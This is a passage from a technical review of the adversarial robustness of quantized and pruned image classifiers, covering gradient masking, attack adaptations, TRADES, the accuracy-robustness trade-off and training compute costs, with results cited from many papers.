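On the forward pass, the two $x$ terms cancel, so $y$ is the rounded value. On the backward pass, the program treats the second term as a constant, so the derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$ is 1. If a larger $y$ would lower the loss, the update raises $x$ from 0.43 to 0.44, though $y$ stays at 0.4 for now.

This is the gradient of a different function from the one the network computes, and the mismatch matters more when the levels are far apart. *Stabilizing Quantization-Aware Training by Implicit-Regularization on Hessian Matrix* (Pang and Cai, 2025) identifies the biased gradient and rounding errors that pass from layer to layer as sources of instability in QAT. *StableQAT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a smoother substitute from a Fourier analysis of the rounding function. This substitute includes the straight-through estimator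 as a special case and makes training steadier at 2 to 4 bits.

Neither paper is about attacks. Pang and Cai add random noise to the activations during training, but Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments with noisy digits suggest that this is a poor substitute for training on attacked inputs.

### How rounding hides a weakness

Suppose the quantization levels are 0.1 apart. An activation of 0.52 rounds to 0.5 and one of 0.56 rounds to 0.6, so an attacker who raises the activation by 0.04 moves the output by 0.1. But the rounding function's gradient is zero at both points, so plain PGD can't use it to find that change. This is an example of gradient masking, where a network resists gradient attacks because its gradients are uninformative, even though inputs that fool it exist.

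Attackers who can't use gradients can estimate them by comparing outputs on either side of a point:

$$\frac{f(x+h) - f(x-h)}{2h}$$

With $h = 0.001$, the estimated gradient of the rounding function is 0 at 0.52 and 50 at 0.55, although the function's average slope is 1. Costa and Pinto estimated gradients this way for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. About 70% of the gradient entries were zero at 32 bits, 73% at 16 bits and 88% at 8 bits.

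They then attacked the same network, which had no adversarial training, at each precision. ZOO estimates gradients from the class probabilities. The Square attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that increase the error. The Boundary attack uses only the predicted label and searches for the smallest change that fools the network, without a fixed budget.

| Attack | 32 bits | 16 bits | 8 bits |
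|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| ZOO | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% |
| Square, changes of about 0.01 per pixel value | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% |

The 8-bit network is less robust than its near-immunity to the first two attacks suggests. When Costa and Pinto ran the Square attack on the 32-bit network and gave the resulting images to the 8-bit one, its accuracy fell to 29.9%. An attack aimed at a different network should not do better than a direct one, so the 82.3% mostly reflects the direct attack's failure to find images that fool the 8-bit network.

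Costa and Pinto nevertheless conclude that 8-bit networks are generally more robust, because the Boundary attack needed changes about seven times as large (an L2 norm of 1.38, against 0.19 at 32 bits). That ratio probably overstates the difference in robustness, since the transferred Square images fooled the 8-bit network most of the time with changes averaging only 0.65.

Rounding makes some attacks fail. DeepFool stops as soon as an image crosses the decision boundary of the network it targets. Images it made against the 32-bit network cut that network's accuracy to 6.6%, but the 8-bit network still classified 78.4% of them correctly. A transferred attack should therefore use its whole perturbation budget instead of stopping at the first success.

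### Adapting the attack

If the activations are rounded, the usual remedy is to run PGD with the straight-through estimator. At 0.52, the estimator gives the attack a gradient of 1 instead of 0, so the attack moves upward and reaches the jump at 0.55.

Networks with very coarse weights can mask gradients in another way. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) studied binary networks, whose weights are all −1 or 1. A binary ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images had 26.98% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, while its full-precision counterpart had zero. Using 20 random restarts lowered the binary network's accuracy only to 17.91%. More PGD steps did not strengthen the attack, and adversarial images made on the full-precision network fooled the binary one more often than a direct attack did.

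The cause was the size of the scores that the network gives to the classes. It was not rounding, because the activations were at full precision. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) had already reported a binary network with scores about four times as large as those of a full-precision one. If the correct class scores 120 more than its only rival, the rival's probability is about $e^{-120}$, or $10^{-52}$. In 32-bit arithmetic this becomes zero, and so does the gradient of the loss for every pixel.

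Gupta and Ajanthan's solution is to multiply all the scores by a constant $c$ during the attack. This preserves their order, so the network's predictions stay the same. With $c = 0.025$ the gap of 120 becomes 3, the rival's probability rises to about 5%, and the gradient becomes usable:

$$\nabla_x L = c\,\big(p(c) - y\big)^{\top} J$$

Here $p(c)$ lists the probabilities after scaling, $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and $J$ describes how each score changes with each pixel. If $c$ is too large, $p(c) - y$ vanishes, and if $c$ is too small, the whole product vanishes. One version of the attack searches for the $c$ at which the gradient is most sensitive to changes in the image. The other sets $c$ from the average singular value of $J$ and keeps the correct class's probability below 99%.

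Both versions reduced the accuracy of the binary ResNet-18 and four other binary architectures to 0.00% under the same budget. For a binary ResNet-18 with adversarial training, they lowered accuracy only slightly, from 41.34% under PGD to 40.67%. A poor choice of $c$ can make the attack much weaker. With $c$ fixed at 0.1, the adversarially trained network kept 54.22% accuracy.

Adversarial training doesn't always prevent gradient masking. Lin and colleagues reproduced an earlier defense that rounds activations to 2 bits after a tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs. After PGD training, a ResNet-18 with this defense had 71.03% accuracy under a direct PGD attack but only 61.57% on adversarial images made with another network. When they replaced tanh with a clipped linear function, the direct attack became the stronger one, with accuracy at 48.90%, compared with 59.44% on the other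 network's images.

### Testing the network that will run on the device

A simulated quantized network usually does its arithmetic in floating point, and the device may round at different points or handle ranges differently. The final test should therefore use the integer model that will be deployed. Costa and Pinto could not run gradient attacks directly on their integer model because the number of fractional bits varied even within a layer. Instead, they made the attacked images at full precision, rounded them to the values the integer model accepts, and counted its mistakes.

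A good procedure is to make the attacked images on a simulation with the straight-through estimator, round them in this way, and run them through the integer model. A good test also includes attacked images made on the full-precision network and an attack that needs only labels, in case the simulation masks its gradients.

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested how closely such a simulation matches real hardware, using two small networks that identify imagined movements from recordings of brain activity. The 8-bit version on an Nvidia board agreed with the simulation on 97.8% of attacked inputs for one network and 95.0% for the other. Accuracy under attack differed between board and simulation by 0.2 and 0.5 points, so the simulation was a good guide, but not precise enough to rank two networks half a point apart. The board ran some operations at 32 bits, so the test did not cover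 a fully integer version.

In the simulation, 8-bit rounding made almost no difference to robustness. The first network scored 22.83% at full precision, 22.57% after PTQ and 22.52% after QAT, under PGD with 20 steps and five restarts at a budget of 0.005 on standardized signals. Attacks computed on the full-precision version were slightly weaker against the quantized versions than direct attacks, as expected when gradients work. None of these networks was adversarially trained.

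An attacker can also succeed without access to the weights. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, queried an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network 50,000 times and trained a full-precision ResNet-50 on the labels it returned. The copy gave the same label as the original on about 83% of images. Adversarial images generated on the copy using PGD at 8/255 cut the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%.

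In Huckelberry and colleagues' tests, the quantized network was about as vulnerable to the attack as the 32-bit original, though earlier direct attacks had made it look safer. As a control, they ran the same attack on the 32-bit version, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 40.2%. This result doesn't support their conclusion that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantized hardware.

### How small changes grow, and the Lipschitz penalty

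Rounding can enlarge a perturbation or remove it. When rounded to one decimal place, 0.52 and 0.56 become 0.5 and 0.6, which are further apart, while 0.52 and 0.54 both become 0.5. Lin and colleagues measured this effect after the first layer of a wide residual network with 3-bit rounding. Rounding reduced the relative difference between clean and attacked activations for attacks up to about 3/255 and increased it for larger attacks. Later layers amplify the difference, so even a change that is harmless at first can grow enough to cross rounding boundaries deeper in the network.

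Their defense, also called Defensive Quantization, limits this growth through the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a whole network it is at most the product of the layers' constants. The method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_l \|W_l^{\top} W_l - I\|^2$$

The identity matrix $I$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If $W^{\top}W = I$, all the singular values of $W$ are 1 and the layer can't lengthen any change in its input. The penalty also raises small singular values toward 1, so it favors the evenly spread layers that are less vulnerable in Barsbey and colleagues' theory.

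Lin and colleagues trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with one gradient-sign step at 8/255:

| Bits for activations | Ordinary quantization | With the penalty ($\lambda = 0.001$) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 39.3% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 51.3% |

The penalty appears to remove the damage completely under this attack, which is weak. Under ten-step PGD with the same budget, a 1-bit network with the penalty scored 4%, against 1% for an ordinary full-precision network. On SVHN, they scored 10% and 5%. The penalty alone therefore fails as a defense in Lin and colleagues' own test.

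They also report that the defense consistently improves robustness to attacks made on another network, which would be evidence against gradient masking. But in their CIFAR-10 results, it made networks without adversarial training less robust to these attacks. Accuracy under transferred PGD at 8/255 fell from 64% to 50%.

It looks more useful when combined with adversarial training. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50% and under transferred PGD from 83% to 86%. The direct PGD attack used only ten steps of 1/255, and the paper predates AutoAttack, so the six-point gain still needs testing against a stronger attack.

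*Defensive Approximation* (2020) later tested a 4-bit network under the name "defensive quantization", and PGD images from the full-precision network fooled it about 74% of the time. However, the paper describes the training as DoReFa-Net, a standard method for low-bit networks, so the training may not have included the penalty. The result is therefore weak evidence against Lin and colleagues' method.

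### What each bit width costs

Three papers give figures for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, at full precision and after quantization. All three used a form of PGD at 8/255. In cells with two figures, the first is clean accuracy and the second is robust accuracy.

| Quantization | Source | Full precision | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, PTQ without fine-tuning | Thorsteinsson and colleagues | 85.7% / 57.2% | 85.6% / 58.1% |
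| 8 bits, QAT | Thorsteinsson and colleagues | 85.8% / 57.9% | 83.2% / 55.4% |
| 2-bit activations, trained with rounding | Lin and colleagues | 83.5% / 50.5% | 79.0% / 48.9% |
| 1-bit weights, trained with rounding | Gupta and Ajanthan | Robust only: 47.2% | Robust only: 40.7% |

The attacks differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. At 8 bits, PTQ did not measurably reduce robustness, while QAT reduced it by about 2.5 points. Using 1-bit weights reduced it by about 6.5 points, even with adversarial training throughout. The 2-bit network lost more clean accuracy than robust accuracy.

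Thorsteinsson and colleagues also compared PTQ and QAT after adversarial fine-tuning. PTQ reached 84.31% accuracy on clean images and 57.23% under PGD, while QAT reached 83.19% and 55.38%. Accuracy under attack varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so PTQ's lead is probably real, though they tested with the same mild attack they used in training. QAT also took much longer to train. On Fashion-MNIST, QAT was slightly better on clean images (88.27% against 87.51%) and slightly worse under attack (81.18% against 82.65%).

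At 4 bits, QAT held up better on ResNet-18, in both clean and robust accuracy. It failed on the eight-layer network for Fashion-MNIST, which has far fewer spare weights to compensate for the rounding error. In the larger experiments, going from 16 to 4 bits lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by nine points for a fine-tuned WideResNet-50 and by about three for a vision transformer. Robust accuracy was below 4% throughout, too low for a useful comparison.

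Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, found a clear advantage for QAT. They trained on PGD attacks with 7 steps and tested with 20 steps at a budget of 0.03:

| Training | Precision | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Full | 79.28% | 3.21% |
| Standard | QAT | 74.92% | 52.64% |
| Standard | PTQ | 71.77% | 8.32% |
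| Adversarial | Full | 78.25% | 74.53% |
| Adversarial | QAT | 71.83% | 68.60% |
| Adversarial | PTQ | 65.29% | 62.85% |

With adversarial training, QAT is 5.8 points more accurate than PTQ under attack and 6.5 points more accurate on clean images. Both networks keep about 96% of their clean accuracy under attack, so QAT's advantage comes from making fewer mistakes overall. PTQ also lowered clean accuracy by 13 points here, far more than 8-bit rounding normally does, which suggests that it used fewer than 8 bits or badly chosen ranges.

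The attack was probably also too weak. A standard QAT network had 52.64% robust accuracy, which strongly suggests gradient masking, and the adversarially trained full-precision network lost fewer than four points.

At 8 bits, it is sensible to round a robust model, test it, and fine-tune only if the test shows a loss. At 4 bits or fewer, quantization-aware training (QAT) on adversarial images is the better starting point if the network is large enough.

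### Patches that survive rounding

A patch attack changes a small area of the image by any amount and leaves the rest alone. Its large, high-contrast changes are much harder for rounding to erase. Guesmi and colleagues made patches on a 32-bit ResNet-20 and applied them to a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. The patches fooled the 32-bit version 84.2% of the time, the 8-bit version 79.6% and the 2-bit version 75.2%. Quantization helped more on ImageNet, where one attack's success rate on a ResNet-34 fell from 98.1% at 32 bits to 52.3% at 2 bits.

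Adversarial training on patches protected networks less when the precision changed. A QAT network trained this way was fooled by 40.6% of 8 by 8 patches of the kind it had trained on, but by 71.4% of patches made for 4 bits. For the full-precision network the increase was smaller, from 40.4% to 62.1%.

Their defense, QADT-R, tries to close this gap with three changes to training:

- It makes the patches on a network with simulated rounding.
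- It switches between bit widths during training, so that the network doesn't adapt to only one.
- It adds random perturbations to the gradient computation, to make patches harder to optimize.

Guesmi and colleagues report that QADT-R cuts the success rate of patches by up to 25% compared with earlier defenses, and by over 40% for unfamiliar patches, while lowering clean accuracy by less than 2%. The first two changes address the mismatch in precision directly. The third deliberately disrupts the attacker's gradients, a form of gradient masking, so the fairest test of QADT-R would use patches made on a network without it.

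## What it costs in clean accuracy

Adversarial fine-tuning usually lowers clean accuracy. Thorsteinsson and colleagues' pruned ResNet-18 scored 81.98% on CIFAR-10 after adversarial fine-tuning and 89.74% after standard fine-tuning.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training on full datasets lowered clean accuracy, and that larger perturbation budgets during training lowered it more. This result isn't obvious, because attacked images are extra training examples with correct labels, and extra examples normally help. They did help when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST.

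### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss with an artificial task. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } q \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

With $q = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is nearly useless, because it averages 0.03 on the correct side of zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

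Standard training therefore favors the weak features. But an attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature against the label, which moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03 and cuts accuracy to 0.1%. The same budget is far too small to flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

No classifier can have both advantages. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy at this budget is at most $\frac{q}{1-q}\,\delta$. With $q = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, so to reach 99%, the classifier must get at least four-fifths of these right by relying on the weak features instead. On the other 95% of inputs, the attacker can reverse the weak features so that they disagree with the strong feature in the same way. The classifier then gets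 at least four-fifths of those inputs wrong, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%.

More training data would not remove the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness here, because it is inherent in the task. Tsipras and colleagues saw similar behavior in linear classifiers on MNIST. The standard classifier used even weakly predictive features, while the robust one did not.

### Are real images like this?

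Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness are not inherently in conflict. They compared CIFAR-10 training images from different classes and found that even the closest pair differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, almost seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031 (8/255). On SVHN, the smallest difference was 0.094 after they removed three faulty images.

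If classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible image. An attacker who moves the input by less than $r$ leaves it within $r$ of its true class and more than $r$ from every other class. In Tsipras and colleagues' task the classes overlap, so this argument doesn't apply.

However, this classifier requires every possible image of a cat, not just those in the training set. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn, but warns that neither fact means a robust one can be learned from data.

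Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that generalization is the main problem. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network was almost as accurate as their standard one on clean training images (99.84% versus 100%) but much less accurate on clean test images (83.51% versus 93.81%). Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced the accuracy loss. For a network trained with TRADES on SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under PGD-10 from 54.37% to 62.41%.

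The two positions are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfect classifier may exist for a given dataset, but point out that networks may still rely on fragile features. Current methods do lower clean accuracy, but on these datasets the loss doesn't seem unavoidable.

### Moving along the trade-off with TRADES

TRADES makes the compromise adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the robust error in two:

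$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but an attacker can push across the decision boundary. Adding it to the clean error gives the total error under attack. For the pruned ResNet-18, standard fine-tuning gives a clean error of 10.26% and a boundary error of 89.74%, for a total of 100%. Adversarial fine-tuning gives a higher clean error, 18.02%, but a much lower boundary error, 24.99%, for a total of 43.01%.

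In the TRADES loss, the ordinary loss on clean images reduces the clean error, and a penalty for changed predictions, weighted by $\beta$, reduces the boundary error. The penalty doesn't use the label. The attack looks for the permitted change that most alters the network's predictions, and it has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the penalty's gradient is zero at the original.

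Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\beta$ (which they write as $1/\lambda$) and tested it with 20-step PGD at 0.031:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
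| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.5 |

The first gains in robustness reduce clean accuracy only slightly, but the last ones reduce it much more. Going from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises robust accuracy by one, which is worthwhile only if attacks are common or very harmful.

### Whether compression makes the trade-off steeper

The best evidence comes from Sehwag and colleagues, who compared standard and adversarial fine-tuning on the same pruned robust networks. The table gives the clean accuracy after standard fine-tuning minus the clean accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning, in percentage points. WRN-28-5 is a wide residual network.

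| Network and what they removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-5, single weights | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| VGG16, single weights | 4.0 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| VGG16, filters | 6.0 | 9.4 | 17.4 |
| WRN-28-5, filters | 7.5 | 13.6 | 23.2 |

Adversarial fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy, relative to standard fine-tuning, by more as pruning increases. This holds in every row, and the loss grows much faster when filters are removed. Part of the increase is an artifact, because the heavily pruned networks also had more epochs of standard fine-tuning, which raised their clean accuracy. For WRN-28-5 with single weights removed, this accounts for 1.5 of the 2.0 points of increase. It can't explain the results for filters, where the WRN-28-5's clean accuracy fell by 2.2 points with standard fine-tuning and by 17.9 with adversarial fine-tuning as pruning rose from 50% to 90%.

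So adversarial fine-tuning does reduce clean accuracy more after heavy filter pruning, as one would expect if robust decision boundaries need more capacity. Another possible reason is that adversarially trained networks are more sensitive to changes in their weights, a result that *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites from earlier work on dense networks. The effect is small at milder compression. Thorsteinsson and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost 7.8 points of clean accuracy with half its filters removed and 6.5 points at 8 bits.

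The cost also depends on how the small network was made. In *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?*, the small MNIST network that failed under adversarial training reached 98.25% clean accuracy with standard training. The clean accuracy of the robust network pruned to the same size was only two percentage points below that.

### Deciding whether the exchange is worthwhile

Suppose someone has to choose between the two versions of the pruned ResNet-18. After standard fine-tuning it scores 89.74% on clean images and 0% under attack, and after adversarial fine-tuning 81.98% and 56.99%. If a share $p$ of inputs is attacked, the second version makes fewer mistakes when

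$$81.98\,(1-p) + 56.99\,p \;>\; 89.74\,(1-p), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{7.76}{64.75} \approx 12\%$$

The 56.99% comes from a mild PGD attack, and AutoAttack would probably give a lower figure. Zhang and colleagues' larger TRADES network scored 56.61% under 20-step PGD but 53.08% under AutoAttack on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists two established methods that give a small dense network 81% to 82% clean accuracy and about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack. If the pruned network's true accuracy under attack is 45%, the threshold rises to 7.76/52.76, or about 15%. If it is 20%, the threshold rises to 28%.

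The calculation weights all mistakes equally. If a mistake on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as one on a clean input, the threshold falls from 12% to 1.3%.

A fixed $p$ is misleading, though, because $p$ depends on which model the designer picks. Attackers choose their inputs, and they will send more attacks to a model that fails on every one. Yang and colleagues note that a self-driving car will rarely meet an altered street sign, so a designer might reasonably prefer the more accurate model, but that choice could make altered signs more common.

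Attackers can also keep trying until something works. At 56.99% robust accuracy, the chance that ten randomly chosen images all resist attack is about 0.4%. An attacker who needs only one success, such as getting one forbidden image past a filter, will almost certainly succeed against either version. For that kind of threat, average accuracy matters less than how many attempts the system allows and how much harm one success does. It is more useful to ask separately whether the application can tolerate about eight extra mistakes per 100 ordinary inputs and whether 57% robustness would stop the attackers it faces.

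### Reducing the cost

**A smaller training budget** is the simplest option for preserving clean accuracy. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, an attacker with a budget of 0.01 instead of 0.06 can only move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to 0.02. The mean still has the correct sign 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature, so a robust classifier does not need to discard the weak features. The budget should match the attacks that matter in the application, and training at 8/255 out of habit may unnecessarily reduce clean accuracy.

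Extra training data can improve both clean and robust accuracy. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard from late 2020, the wide residual network WRN-70-16 had 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy without additional images, and 91.10% and 65.87% with them. The extra images don't all need labels, since the TRADES penalty doesn't use labels. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise credits unlabeled data with improving the whole trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

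Generated images also work. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, used 50 million images from a diffusion model, which creates pictures by gradually removing noise. They trained a vision transformer with TRADES on different mixtures and tested it with 40-step PGD at 8/255:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
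|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |

Transformers overfit badly on small datasets, so other networks may gain less. With this much data, the TRADES weight $\beta$ also had little effect on robustness. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% without improving AutoAttack accuracy, which went from 71.22% to 70.69%. This fits Yang and colleagues' view that much of the trade-off comes from poor generalization. But these networks were dense and trained for at least 1,000 epochs, so whether generated images would help a compressed network in a three-epoch run is an open question.

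**Averaging the weights** costs almost nothing to try. After each update, the trainer also updates a running average and uses that as the final network:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.995\,\bar\theta + 0.005\,\theta$$

The weight average covers roughly the last 200 updates, about half an epoch on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. If the pruning mask is fixed, the removed weights stay at zero in the average too. Wu and colleagues include averaging in their recipe but did not test it separately, so it's unclear how much it contributes.

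### The best dense networks for comparison

In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 robust networks on RobustBench with standard ones. The newest entries date from 2024. The table shows the most robust network for each dataset and the average loss of clean accuracy among all networks for which Bunzel found a standard version of exactly the same architecture:

| Dataset and budget | Most robust network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Average loss of clean accuracy |
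|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

Bunzel also gives a higher average gap for CIFAR-100, 17.5 points, which includes comparisons between architectures that are only similar. That average looks unreliable, because the gap stated for the top CIFAR-100 network implies a standard accuracy of 95.34%, which is the substitute architecture's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

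Wu and colleagues' largest transformer is nearly as robust as the leading models and loses less clean accuracy. It has 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100.

The pruned ResNet-18's 7.76-point loss in clean accuracy is therefore about average for CIFAR-10. It is much less robust than the leading networks, but they are far larger.

### Losses in particular classes

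An average can hide a severe loss in one class. With ten equally common classes, a drop of 7.76 points could mean 7.76 points in each class, or 77.6 points in one and none in the rest. Thorsteinsson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which compression barely changed overall accuracy but sharply raised errors on some subsets of the data. Their results, like those of Sehwag and colleagues, are averages over all classes, so they don't show which classes lose accuracy when a compressed network is made more robust. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, seem the most likely to lose accuracy, because the boundary between them has less room to move.

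Measuring clean accuracy for each class requires no extra training. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so at 80% accuracy the sampling error is about 1.3 points, and an eight-point drop in one class would be clear. CIFAR-100 has only 100 per class, which raises the error to 4 points. Comparing per-class accuracy across dense and compressed networks, each with standard and with adversarial training, can separate the effect of compression from that of adversarial training.

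## What it costs in compute, and cheaper substitutes

Adversarial fine-tuning takes longer than standard fine-tuning because the attack has to run on every batch before each weight update. Each PGD step needs a forward pass and a backward pass to get the gradient with respect to the pixels. The weight update then needs another forward and backward pass. An epoch with $K$ attack steps therefore takes about as much compute as $K+1$ standard epochs.

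With one standard epoch as the unit, some of the training runs from earlier sections compare as follows:

| Training run | Epochs | $K$ | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorsteinsson and colleagues, adversarial training | 20 | 20 | 420 |
| Thorsteinsson and colleagues, adversarial fine-tuning | 3 | 20 | 63 |
| *ARMOR*, adversarial fine-tuning | 10 | 10 | 110 |
| Piras and colleagues, *S2AP*, all three stages | 100 + 20 + 100 | 10 | 2,420 |

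The rule can overestimate or underestimate the compute needed. A backward pass computes gradients for the activations and for the weights, with about equal compute for each, and the attack doesn't use the weight gradients. A program that skips them saves about a third of each attack step, so an epoch with 20 steps takes about 14 units instead of 21. The rule underestimates TRADES, which also trains on the clean images and so adds about one unit per epoch. The *S2AP* experiments used TRADES, so 2,640 units is probably closer for them. *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (Jian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) puts adversarial training at 3 to 30 times the compute of ordinary training, which matches the rule for 2 to 29 attack steps.

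In *S2AP*, 20 epochs of ordinary mask search for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 took 3.27 hours on one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card. If pretraining and fine-tuning epochs take as long as mask search epochs, the whole pipeline would take about 36 hours. The same 20-epoch search took 1.41 hours for a VGG16 and 6.12 hours for a wide residual network. On ImageNet, five epochs for a ResNet50 took 15 hours.

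S2AP adds score perturbation to the mask search, which made that stage take 6% to 23% longer. (The paper's percentages are mostly a little lower because, for six of the seven networks, they give the extra time as a share of the longer total.) These timings are for runs with perturbation in every epoch. S2AP normally skips it in the first five of the 20 epochs, so the real overhead is smaller.

Checking for robust overfitting takes little compute by comparison. A 20-step attack on 1,000 held-out images takes 20,000 passes, or 0.4 units, where one unit is one pass for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

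### What the CIFAR-10 times leave out

Thorsteinsson and colleagues report that adversarial training took about 118 minutes on CIFAR-10, while three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning took about 14. They estimate around 10 minutes for a compressed network. If time were proportional to the number of epochs, three epochs would take three-twentieths of 118 minutes, or about 18, so the measured saving is slightly larger than expected.

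They don't say which kind of compression the 10 minutes is for. It was presumably filter pruning, since a network with fewer filters also takes less arithmetic to train. Quantization would not have made the fine-tuning faster, because they trained in floating point.

The comparison omits the compute used to train the starting network. In the first version of the study, Thorsteinsson and colleagues mention that the ResNet-18 had already been trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for 300 epochs. That is 300 units, almost five times as much compute as the fine-tuning.

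Including pretraining, the fine-tuning route takes 363 units of compute. The paper's definition of adversarial training implies that the adversarially trained network started from random weights. In that case it took 420 units, and fine-tuning saved only 14%. The description of the experiments also allows that it started from the same pretrained network, in which case it took 720 units and fine-tuning saved about half. Both savings are far smaller than the eightfold reduction suggested by the times of 118 and 14 minutes.

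The 300 epochs count only for someone starting from nothing. For a company that already runs a standard model, or someone who has downloaded one, that training is already done, so 63 units is the right figure. Someone who already has a robust dense model may not need to fine-tune at all after rounding it to 8 bits.

The saving also depends on the baseline, and twenty epochs is a short adversarial training run. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 110 epochs with ten steps, which comes to 1,210 units. Three epochs of fine-tuning use one-nineteenth of that compute, but the longer run also produced a network with well-tested robustness.

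### Getting the attack almost for free

The most obvious way to save compute is to use fewer attack steps. Going from ten steps to five cuts the compute per epoch from 11 units to 6. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) describes a less obvious way, which uses each backward pass twice, once to update the weights and once to update the perturbation. An ordinary backward pass already does most of the computation needed for the pixel gradient, but standard training doesn't use it for that purpose.

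One weight update per batch would leave the perturbation with a single step, so the method replays each batch $m$ times:

1. Run a forward and backward pass on the images with the current perturbation.
2. Update the weights to lower the loss.
3. Move the perturbation one step to raise the loss, and project it back into the budget.
4. Repeat with the same images until the batch has had $m$ passes, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

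Each pass through the data now takes $m$ units. Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by $m$, so the total is about the same as for standard training. They report robustness comparable to PGD training on CIFAR-10, with training 7 to 30 times as fast as other strong methods.

The perturbation is always slightly out of date because each step uses a gradient from before the latest weight update. The network also trains on the same images several times in a row, which can make it fit the current batch but perform worse on earlier ones if $m$ is large.

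A short fine-tuning run of three epochs can't sensibly be cut to three-eighths of an epoch, so the replays add compute instead of replacing epochs. With $m=8$, three passes through the data take 24 units, compared with 63 for PGD with 20 steps. That is still much less compute, and it includes eight times as many weight updates.

### Single-step training and its sudden failure

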